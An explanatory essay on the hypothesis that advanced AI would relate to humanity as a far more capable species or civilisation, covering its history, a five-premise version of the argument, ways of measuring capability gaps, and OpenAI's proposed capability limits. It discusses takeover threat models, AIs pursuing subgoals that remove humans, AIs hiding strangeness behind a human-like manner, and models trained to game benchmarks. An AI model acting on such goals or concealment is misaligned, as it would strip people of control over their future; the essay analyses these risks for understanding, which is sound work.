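# AI as a Far More Advanced Species or Civilisation: What the Catastrophe Hypothesis Assumes and How It Is Argued

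## What the hypothesis says and where it comes from

Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to relate to humanity as a far more capable species or civilisation relates to a weaker one, and they conclude that humanity could lose control of its future or die out. The usual illustration is that humans decide what happens to gorillas, which have no similar power over humans. If people build machines that surpass them by a similar margin, they could have as little power over those machines as gorillas have over humans.

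The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the argument in about its shortest form in 2024, in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Carlsmith's only premise is that AGIs "would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans", and he concludes that this is scary. He calls the reasoning "very far from airtight", and it does leave open what goals the second species would have, whether its members would act together, and why its power would lead to harm. He still uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the danger, because he thinks the intuition behind it is sound.

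### Three comparisons

People who argue this way draw on three different comparisons, often in the same breath.

The species comparison, also called the "second species argument" or the "gorilla problem", puts AI in the place of humans and humans in the place of other animals. It stresses the size of the gap between the two. A gorilla cannot understand why people cut a road through its forest, let alone negotiate the route. People decided the fate of gorillas without having to defeat them in a war, and most of the people who did so were pursuing other aims.

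The civilisation comparison likens AI to a technologically stronger society that meets a weaker one. The usual example is Spain's conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. Both sides had human brains, and the people who lost could talk to the invaders, ally with them and copy their methods. The comparison therefore requires only a lead in technology and organisation, not a mind that exceeds the human mind as the human mind exceeds a gorilla's. It focuses on what one group does to another when it has such a lead.

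In the alien comparison, building advanced AI is like learning that a more capable alien species is about to arrive. Aliens would share no ancestry with humans, so nobody could assume that they had human motives. The news would also come with a date, which is why people reach for this comparison when they want to ask what anyone is doing to prepare. Carlsmith dwells on the strangeness. Companies train AIs to seem human-like, he points out, and an AI may have incentives to seem more human than it is, so the strangeness could lie behind an agreeable manner. (He also notes the obvious misfit, that people get to build these particular aliens.)

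An objection to one comparison may not apply to another. For example, a reader who doubts that any mind could surpass humans as far as humans surpass gorillas has an objection to the species comparison, but not to the civilisation comparison, which requires a far smaller lead. The comparisons also differ in their evidence. We can study what happened to gorillas and the Aztecs, and why, but nobody has met an alien, so the alien comparison can only bring out what people already believe about such a meeting.

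### From Butler to Hinton

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection. He asked what creature would succeed man as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

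Butler's letter predicts that life under the machines would be rather comfortable. People generally treat their horses and dogs kindly, and machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them for fuel, for repairs and above all for making more machines. He saw that this dependence would end if machines ever came to reproduce without help, though he thought that day very remote. Yet he then called for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how much of this he meant, but the letter distinguishes losing control from suffering as a result, which later writers often treat as the same thing.

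Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, applied the idea to computers. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he argued that thinking machines would not take long to surpass people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his audience to Butler. In a radio broadcast the same year, he compared this prospect with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humanity, and judged the machines the nearer danger, though not a very near one. *Mocking AI Panic*, a 2015 article that looks back at such warnings, quotes his estimate that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

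In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason for the gap between machine and human intelligence to grow very large. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. In this "intelligence explosion", human intelligence would fall far behind. Good was in favour of it, and held that human survival depends on building the machine early. He raised the danger only in a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

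Much depends on that proviso, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge challenged it in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He quoted Good's passage and replied that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a precedent from natural history in *Robot* (1999). When a land bridge joined the two Americas, placental mammals from the north displaced most of the marsupials of the south, and Moravec expected robots in a completely free market to affect people in the same way. He was fairly cheerful about this prospect because he regarded the robots as humanity's children.

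In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in *The Huffington Post* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that "it might also be the last", a line that *Mocking AI Panic* quotes. The same article contains a well-known statement of the alien comparison. The four asked whether people would simply reply "we'll leave the lights on" if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They thought the world was treating AI in more or less that way.

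The comparison then became a way to answer objections, such as the common suggestion that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in 2015 by asking why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had never "flicked the off switch to humanity", though they had reason to. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page that collects versions of the argument, quotes the remark. Bostrom's explanation is that humans foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this. Russell supplied the name "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He asked whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines, which leaves open the possibility that they can.

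The other name, the "second species" argument, comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo thought the early arguments fitted modern machine learning poorly and the recent ones were brief and scattered. He therefore wrote out the argument in premises, so that readers could see where it might fail. Three years later the name turned up at the US National Intelligence University. As Sankaran reported in *Disturbing research warns AI may be 'Great Filter'* (2023), the university's Mark Bailey proposed that humans might have found no sign of other civilisations in the galaxy because intelligent species may build AI and then perish. Bailey compared humans to the Neanderthals, who were much closer to modern humans in ability than any gorilla is. His version falls somewhere between the species comparison and the civilisation comparison.

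By 2026 the alien comparison was in the news. In September Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", as ABC News reported in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Jagran, in *'हम किसी एलियन को बुलावा दे रहे'* (2026), reports that he told a television interviewer that people have compared superintelligence to summoning an alien species, and that the thought of a mind nobody fully understands is frightening even without a particular doomsday scenario.

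Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks, told the *Guardian* in October, "Now we're creating alien beings", and added that people had only a couple of years to adapt. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) also covers his dispute with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, and that this had since happened. He used the phrase "alien beings" again when he spoke to Channel 4 News in November. According to *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he complained in that conversation that far too little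 effort goes into working out how humans could share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

These remarks show that people who know the technology well find the comparison apt, but they don't establish that it holds, which would require the intermediate steps of the argument.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The more capable party controls the fate of the less capable.
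2. AIs will surpass humans by a comparable margin.
3. AIs will act as agents, and together enough to count as one party.
4. Their aims will conflict with human interests.
5. People will fail to prevent this through how they build and train AIs.

The conclusion is that humanity faces disempowerment or extinction.

Premise 1 generalises from past cases, such as those of the gorillas and the Aztecs, while the remaining premises are about AI. The word "comparable" in premise 2 connects the two parts, because it requires AI's margin over humans to be similar to the margin in whatever cases support premise 1. Someone who defends premise 1 by pointing to gorillas has to show that AI will surpass humans about as far as humans surpass gorillas. Someone who relies on the Spanish conquests can argue for a much smaller lead, but has to show that a lead of that size decided the outcome. It is easy to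 misuse "comparable" by supporting premise 1 with gorillas and then defending only a Spanish-sized lead for AI.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 each rule out a way very capable AI could exist without disaster. If AIs never became agents, they would be extraordinarily powerful tools, and humanity's fate would depend on the people who controlled them. If they were agents without a common cause, humans might survive by playing some off against others. If their aims did not conflict with human interests, the result might resemble Butler's kindly machines, or something much better. And if people could reliably build and train AIs to have acceptable aims, the danger would be real but avoidable, as it is with many technologies.

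Other writers divide the argument differently. Ngo has four premises: people will build superintelligent AIs, these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will be misaligned with human ones, and such AIs will gain control of humanity's future. He claims only a significant chance of each, and only in the absence of "a concerted effort to prevent it". His version depends so heavily on that qualification that it is listed separately above, as premise 5. AI Impacts argues more simply that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive abilities; that if another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, humans will lose control and the future will lose most of its value; and that AI will be that species. This argument leaves out goals, so it doesn't support the step from lost control to lost value, because how bad it is to lose control depends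 on what the new holder does with it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supplied the missing support in a blog post that AI Impacts also quotes. He wrote that if two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will come into conflict, and he identified that thing as dominance over the planet.

In the premises, capability means skill at the tasks that give control over the world, such as building technology, persuading people and planning over long periods. The capability gap is how much better one party is than another at those tasks. A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs, that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. An AGI can do the full range of human cognitive work, but not necessarily much better than people do. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about superintelligence, and the arrival of AGI alone would not make it true.

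An agent is a system that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of goals. A chess program loosely fits this definition, but it plans only moves on the board. The agents in premise 3 would need to plan in the wider world, which is what Ngo means by large-scale goals.

An AI is misaligned if it has goals or behaviour that its makers did not intend and would not want. Misalignment is the usual explanation for the conflict in premise 4, but either can occur without the other. An AI that faithfully served a maker who wanted to become a tyrant would be aligned with that maker and dangerous to everyone else. An AI could also have a quirk that nobody intended and that threatens no one.

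Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, with or without extinction. An existential catastrophe is an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys its long-term prospects. The two definitions overlap but are not equivalent. Butler's domesticated humans are disempowered, even though they are fed, treated well and growing healthier. Whether they have also suffered an existential catastrophe depends on whether people with no say in their future could still have a good one, which reasonable people disagree about. Ngo would presumably count it as a catastrophe, since he fears that humanity will "lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future".

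### Neighbouring dangers

The hypothesis that AI would be like a second species covers only some of the ways AI could do great harm. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort several dozen possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose agency causes them. The hypothesis belongs with what they call non-aligned AI.

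The hypothesis does not cover misuse, in which a person, a state or a doomsday cult deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance by sending out swarms of small armed drones or getting help with dangerous biotechnology. The AI may be perfectly obedient throughout, and its obedience is what makes it useful to the attacker. Under premises 4 and 5, that obedience will be missing.

The hypothesis also does not cover accidents with narrow systems, which work in a single domain and may well be better than any human there. Turchin and Denkenberger list a failure in critical infrastructure and a mistaken command to an army of robots. They also cite a real, much smaller case of human error, in which a self-driving Uber car crashed while its safety driver was not watching the road. Such accidents can kill large numbers of people without any machine having planned anything.

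Slow economic displacement is harder to separate from the hypothesis because, if it went far enough, it could leave people with as little control as a takeover would. Employers replace workers with machines because the machines are cheaper, and each decision makes sense to the person who makes it. No AI has to aim at the result. Turchin and Denkenberger group unemployment caused by AI, and an economy that grows away from humans altogether, with arms races under the interaction of many agents. The five premises describe AIs whose own aims conflict with human interests, but displacement could happen with AIs that have no aims beyond their current task. If the systems running such an economy later acquired goals of their own, the hypothesis would apply to them.

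The hypothesis does, however, include human recklessness as one cause of the catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger have a category for people who accept a small chance of disaster in return for personal gain, which includes owners of large AI companies who put profit above safety. A company that released a system it could not control, because a competitor was about to do the same, would cause the failure in premise 5.

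None of the premises requires malice. Hinton's explanation of how AI could end humanity, which Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, involves neither a human villain nor a machine that hates people. People give an AI a goal, and the AI works out subgoals, or intermediate aims that help it reach that goal. Hinton thinks some of those subgoals could lead it to "want to get rid of people". He similarly told Kennedy that the trouble starts if the AI comes to see humans as an obstacle to something else. The gorilla comparison applies again, since people can clear a forest for farmland without having anything against the animals in it.

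The premises also don't require an AI to be conscious. Carlsmith complains of a "strangely-persistent conflation" between sentience, meaning the capacity to feel, and the kind of agency that might kill people. A system can make plans and carry them out without feeling anything. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk also tend to make the opposite mistake, picturing the dangerous machine as blank and factory-like. Some of the AIs that could kill people might have experiences of their own, as enemy soldiers do. If so, people would owe them some moral consideration and would still have to worry about being killed by them.

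## What "far more advanced" means and how the gap is measured

Premise 2 is about the size of the capability gap. The gap concerns only tasks that give control over the world, so a program could beat everyone alive at Go and crosswords without widening it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists the kinds of task that count: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics. An AI is advanced in Carlsmith's sense if it outperforms the best humans at some of these, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence.

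People sometimes object that intelligence has too many sides for anything to be simply "more intelligent" than something else. Carlsmith replies that a mansion can be better to live in than a shack, even though houses also have many good and bad points. This comparison works when one party is ahead on nearly everything, but it helps less with current AI systems, which are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others.

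It is also hard to say how much better one system is than another. Temperature has an interval scale, on which every degree is the same size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has such a scale for AI. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, can usually rank models, but a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. On some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, succeeding at all is the large gain, and improving the success rate afterwards matters much less. If Lewis is right, nobody can check whether AI's margin over humans equals the human margin over gorillas. We can still compare outcomes by asking what the stronger party can do that the weaker party can neither match nor prevent.

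### Three definitions of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the broadest definition, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. He distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises for an online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far outstrips that of any existing group or individual. It does best on work that can be split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, however long they take. Bostrom illustrates this with the difference between humans and other animals.

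The species comparison is about quality of intelligence, since a gorilla with more time or more companions would still not understand a road plan. The civilisation comparison requires only greater speed and numbers. Bostrom thinks this distinction might not last, because a superintelligence with any one of these advantages could eventually build superintelligences with the others.

Under Ngo's stricter test, a superintelligence must do better than all of humanity could if it coordinated globally without help from other advanced AI. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) instead defines three levels. The first is AI at least as intelligent as an average human, and the second, "AI+", is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third, superintelligence or "AI++", is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

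These definitions can classify the same machine very differently. Suppose engineers copied the mind of an ordinary, competent person onto a computer and ran it ten times faster, so that it did a decade's work in a year. It would be a modest speed superintelligence under Bostrom's scheme (though ten times may not be "much faster"), but it wouldn't even be AI+ under Chalmers's. He assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so the copy is as intelligent as the original person however fast it runs.

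The fast mind also fails Ngo's test, because it does the work of about ten people and humanity has more than eight billion. More speed would help here, though. Ngo notes that transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons do. A mind sped up by that factor would do a year of thinking in about eight seconds. Humanity would still put in far more total hours, but no group of people can do four million years of thinking in one year if each step builds on the last. Whether such a mind would pass the test probably depends on how much of the work people could divide among themselves.

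The catastrophe argument doesn't need Chalmers's definition, which relies on the gap between a human and a mouse. That gap is wider than the one between a human and a gorilla. The definition also compares two distances, which requires a kind of scale that Lewis thinks nobody has. Chalmers acknowledges this and adopts a single measure of intelligence as a simplifying assumption. Ngo's test avoids the problem because it depends only on who would do better. It is also the closest to the argument's conclusion, since people could hardly stop an AI that could outdo all of them acting together. If anything, the test is too strict, because humanity rarely coordinates globally and an AI might take control from a divided humanity without passing the test.

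### Speed, size, copying and shared memory

Arguments for a very large gap often start with hardware. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, points out that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip's clock ticks about two billion times, a ratio of about ten million. Nerve signals travel at no more than a few hundred metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, a ratio of about a million. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figure for the second ratio as about two million, presumably because he assumed slower nerves.

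These ratios compare hardware speeds rather than thinking speeds. One tick of a clock completes only a tiny piece of a calculation, and a large language model needs billions of arithmetic operations to produce each fragment of a word. The speed gains in commercial models are much smaller. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than the model before it, and that customers who pay double can have it 2.5 times faster again. The hardware ratios do show that the pace of the human brain is not a physical limit, so machines could think much faster than people, but how much of that speed engineers will achieve remains unknown.

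Faster signals also allow a machine to be larger than a brain. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and has to fit in a skull. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second crosses ten centimetres of brain in a millisecond, while light covers 300 kilometres in the same time. A machine could fill a warehouse, as supercomputers do, and its parts could still exchange signals sooner than the two sides of a brain can. But the larger machine would be more capable only if its makers found a way to train it that used the extra parts.

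A trained person cannot be copied, so a second surgeon takes as many years to train as the first. Once a company has trained an AI, it can duplicate it with all its skills, and Ngo expects each copy to cost far less to run than the original cost to train. The copies can take on more tasks at once, but they cannot do a kind of task that the original couldn't unless they can break it into pieces that each copy can manage. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone who needs to find a fact on the internet quickly. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one.

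In the comments below that summary, readers argued at length about how much extra minds add to science. A commenter called PhilGoetz had counted major advances from four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose about as much. He blamed organisation, because nobody can read or recognise most of what a huge scientific community produces. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first experiments on it were simple and won a Nobel Prize, but each later one was much harder because the easy ones were gone. The trend fits both explanations, and PhilGoetz had not published his data. AIs that could pass knowledge directly between copies might avoid the problem PhilGoetz described, but if the easy discoveries have run out,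 a million copies would face the same hard problems as everyone else.

Bostrom expects that at least some kinds of AI could share memories in this way. Every copy could know by Tuesday what one copy learned on Monday, including its mistakes. Premise 3 depends on the separate question of whether the copies would also work towards the same ends.

### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combined speed and copying in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each working at about ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is a modern form of the civilisation comparison. Each member resembles a very able human scientist or engineer, and the gap comes from how many there are and how fast they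 work.

If there were a million copies of an AI and each thought 50 times faster than a person, together they would do 50 million person-years of thinking every year. That is about as much as a country of 50 million people could do if they did nothing but think. The copies would not necessarily make 50 million years of progress each year, or even 50.

A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows why it would not. If a share p of a project can go s times faster and the rest cannot go faster at all, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

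1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a tenth of a ten-year project is spent on things that can't be sped up, such as waiting for crops to grow or patients to recover, then p is 0.9. Thinking 50 times faster would speed up the project by a factor of 8.5, so it would take about 14 months. Even if the million copies could divide the thinking perfectly among themselves, a very generous assumption that makes s 50 million, the project would still take a year. The waiting alone takes that long, so the speed-up stays below ten however many copies there are and however fast they think.

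Reducing the waiting does more good. If the AIs cut it from a tenth of the original time to a hundredth, perhaps by replacing field trials with simulations, the limit on the speedup would rise from ten times to a hundred. At only 50 times human speed, the project would still go 34 times faster. Amodei allowed for such delays when he expected his country of geniuses to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That is a factor of about ten, far less than its advantage in numbers and speed.

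The law limits how soon a single project can finish, but it doesn't limit how many projects can run at once. Projects also differ greatly in how much waiting they require. Writing software or a persuasive message involves little waiting on physical processes, while building a chip factory involves a lot. If a country of geniuses were dangerous at all, it would therefore be most dangerous where it could gain power mainly through computers and conversation.

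The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. By Amdahl's law, research would double in speed if AI made half the work almost instant and left the other half unchanged, or if it made all the work go twice as fast. Only the second case leaves much room for further acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this very well because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment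 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Where the gap stood in late 2026

METR also produces the best-known measure of AI ability on a human scale, the "50% time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and work out how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert five hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

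In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons on METR's own tasks, mostly software, were by then doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

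The individual figures are rough. When METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take people instead of timing them. The new tasks were meant to help with this. The time horizon is also limited as a measure of superintelligence. Because it is measured in human hours, it can't include tasks that no human could finish in any amount of time. It could track AI up to expert level but couldn't measure a lead in quality beyond that.

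Open research problems are also hard to place on the scale, because nobody has timed a person solving one. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two such problems in theoretical physics.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Outputs are easy to score when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but hard to score when success takes years to show, as with choosing a research direction.

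The research group Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models averaged 65% in the October round. They expect ordinary benchmarks to overstate what AI can do, because the tests favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to pass them. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, struggled to identify the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work.

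So a model that solved open problems in theoretical physics could not do routine work well enough to satisfy a small research group. By Ngo's test, or even Bostrom's, no public model was a superintelligence in late 2026. On the tasks in Carlsmith's list, AI was already ahead in parts of engineering and science, but people were still better at judging what to work on. Both AI's strengths and its weaknesses are changing quickly. As recently as February, AI failed every task when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job.

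### What an uneven profile does to the word "species"

Mowshowitz reports that the writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because its abilities are so uneven. Models also differ in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks Epoch's index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

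The word "species" suggests a stable set of abilities shared by all members. Those abilities must together be enough to keep them alive. A gorilla that climbed well but could not find food would die without passing on its genes. AI models don't have to be self-sufficient, because people supply whatever they lack. A company can sell a model that is very good at proofs but poor at planning, and let its customers do the planning. Models' abilities also change quickly, and a weakness in one version may be gone from the next a few months later.

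That weakens the comparison for the present. As long as AIs depend on people for some step that matters, people have some power over them, much as Butler's machines depended on people for fuel and repairs. Amdahl's law also applies. If human judgement takes up a tenth of a project's time, AIs can speed the project up less than tenfold, and somebody can still stop it.

But unevenness is poor protection in the long run. Humans are weaker than gorillas and have a worse sense of smell than dogs, yet they control the planet. A weakness matters only if it affects an ability needed to take control. Being unable to keep to a plan for more than a few days would probably make an AI less dangerous, whereas being unable to design an attractive chart would not. We should therefore ask which abilities AI still lacks and whether taking control would require them, which an average score doesn't show.

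### A proposal to limit the gap

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

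The limit is expressed in perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model remains about the next token. To compute it, you take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities to get the "loss", and raise e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of two means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

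OpenAI measures how well its models predict private code that it keeps out of their training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7), and that models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He favours the measure partly because surprising new abilities have mostly arrived as prediction improved, so a limit on prediction might hold back dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. He wants companies to stay within a first limit until they reach a definite milestone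 in monitoring what their models do.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.99 per token, and another predicts the same text equally well but splits it into 30% more tokens. The second model's loss is only 0.76, because the same total uncertainty is spread over more tokens. On OpenAI's scale, that difference equals the gap between GPT-3.5 and a model that can solve open problems, even though the two models in the example are equally capable. Companies could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character, but they would also have to agree on which text to use.

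The Rupture Brief describes a reply on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who gave Anthropic's own loss figures and raised several objections. Each company tests on its own code, so the published scales aren't comparable. More seriously, perplexity doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan expects that if companies limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He also raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

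Kaplan's example seems decisive against perplexity as the only measure, though Pachocki did write of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Those other measurements would have to cover a lot that perplexity doesn't. Perplexity ranks models against each other and has no human reference point, so it can't by itself express a limit relative to people. It also describes a single model and doesn't measure how many copies are running or how fast, so a company could keep to any limit on perplexity and still add another million copies to its country of geniuses.

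## Whether intelligence explains human dominance over other species

Premise 1 is that the more capable party controls the fate of the less capable, and the usual evidence for it is the difference between people and apes. Gorillas are far stronger than people, and many animals of human size can outrun people. Yet gorillas' survival depends on what people do with a few African forests. Strength and speed can't explain this dependence, and the most obvious remaining difference is the brain, which is about three times as large in humans as in great apes.

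Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, sets out at length the case that intelligence explains human dominance before attacking it. There were perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago, and there are more than eight billion today. Humans spread from the savannah into deserts, tundra and ocean islands by inventing clothes, shelters and boats, whereas another species would have had to evolve thicker fur or flippers. Klotz calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire other abilities. If general intelligence gave humans control of the planet, a machine with much more of it could presumably take control from them.

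### Clever animals that control nothing

Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose writer admits to being no expert, points out that leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, and that the cleverest animal in a region doesn't generally dominate the others or wipe out its enemies. AI Impacts gives the example of elephants, which are far more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. Ravens also control very little, although *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that they do about as well as great apes on tests of those skills.

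If control increased steadily with intelligence, there should be at least weak signs of it among these animals. Instead, humans have an enormous amount of control and all the other species have practically none. Humans are unusual in many ways besides intelligence: they have language, they cook, they have hands free to carry things, and they cooperate in large numbers with people they aren't related to. A single case can't show whether intelligence or one of these other traits mattered.

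Klotz cites a 2007 study by Sol and colleagues, who found that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates in the wild. This is some evidence that brains are useful, but surviving is a much smaller achievement than controlling what happens to other species. Klotz's main objection to the value of intelligence also concerns survival. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without any general intelligence. This is a fair reason to doubt that intelligence helps a species to last, but it doesn't count against premise 1, because the crabs have no control over what people do to their habitat.

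A better defence of the premise is that intelligence gives control only above some threshold. Elephants, ravens and chimpanzees would all be below it, so the differences between them would matter little. Commenters on the forum post suggested several thresholds, including the ability to make weapons that beat teeth and claws, to build shelter and store food, and to keep knowledge from one generation to the next. Any of these would fit the facts. But AI would then have to cross a further threshold that humans have not crossed, and the post leaves open whether one exists.

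Timing is a bigger problem for the brain explanation. According to the same discussion, *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old (Klotz says 300,000), while farming is about 12,000 years old, cities 9,000 and writing 5,000. One commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman adds that the Industrial Revolution was almost certainly not caused by people becoming innately cleverer.

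Chapman overstates the first point. Long before anyone farmed, people cooked their food, sewed clothes and spread to Australia and the Americas. Many of the largest animals there died out at around the time people arrived, although researchers dispute how much people were to blame. Chimpanzees have done nothing like this. Still, humans took well over 100,000 years to work out how to plant crops, which would be odd if a human brain were enough by itself.

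### Knowledge that outlives its discoverers

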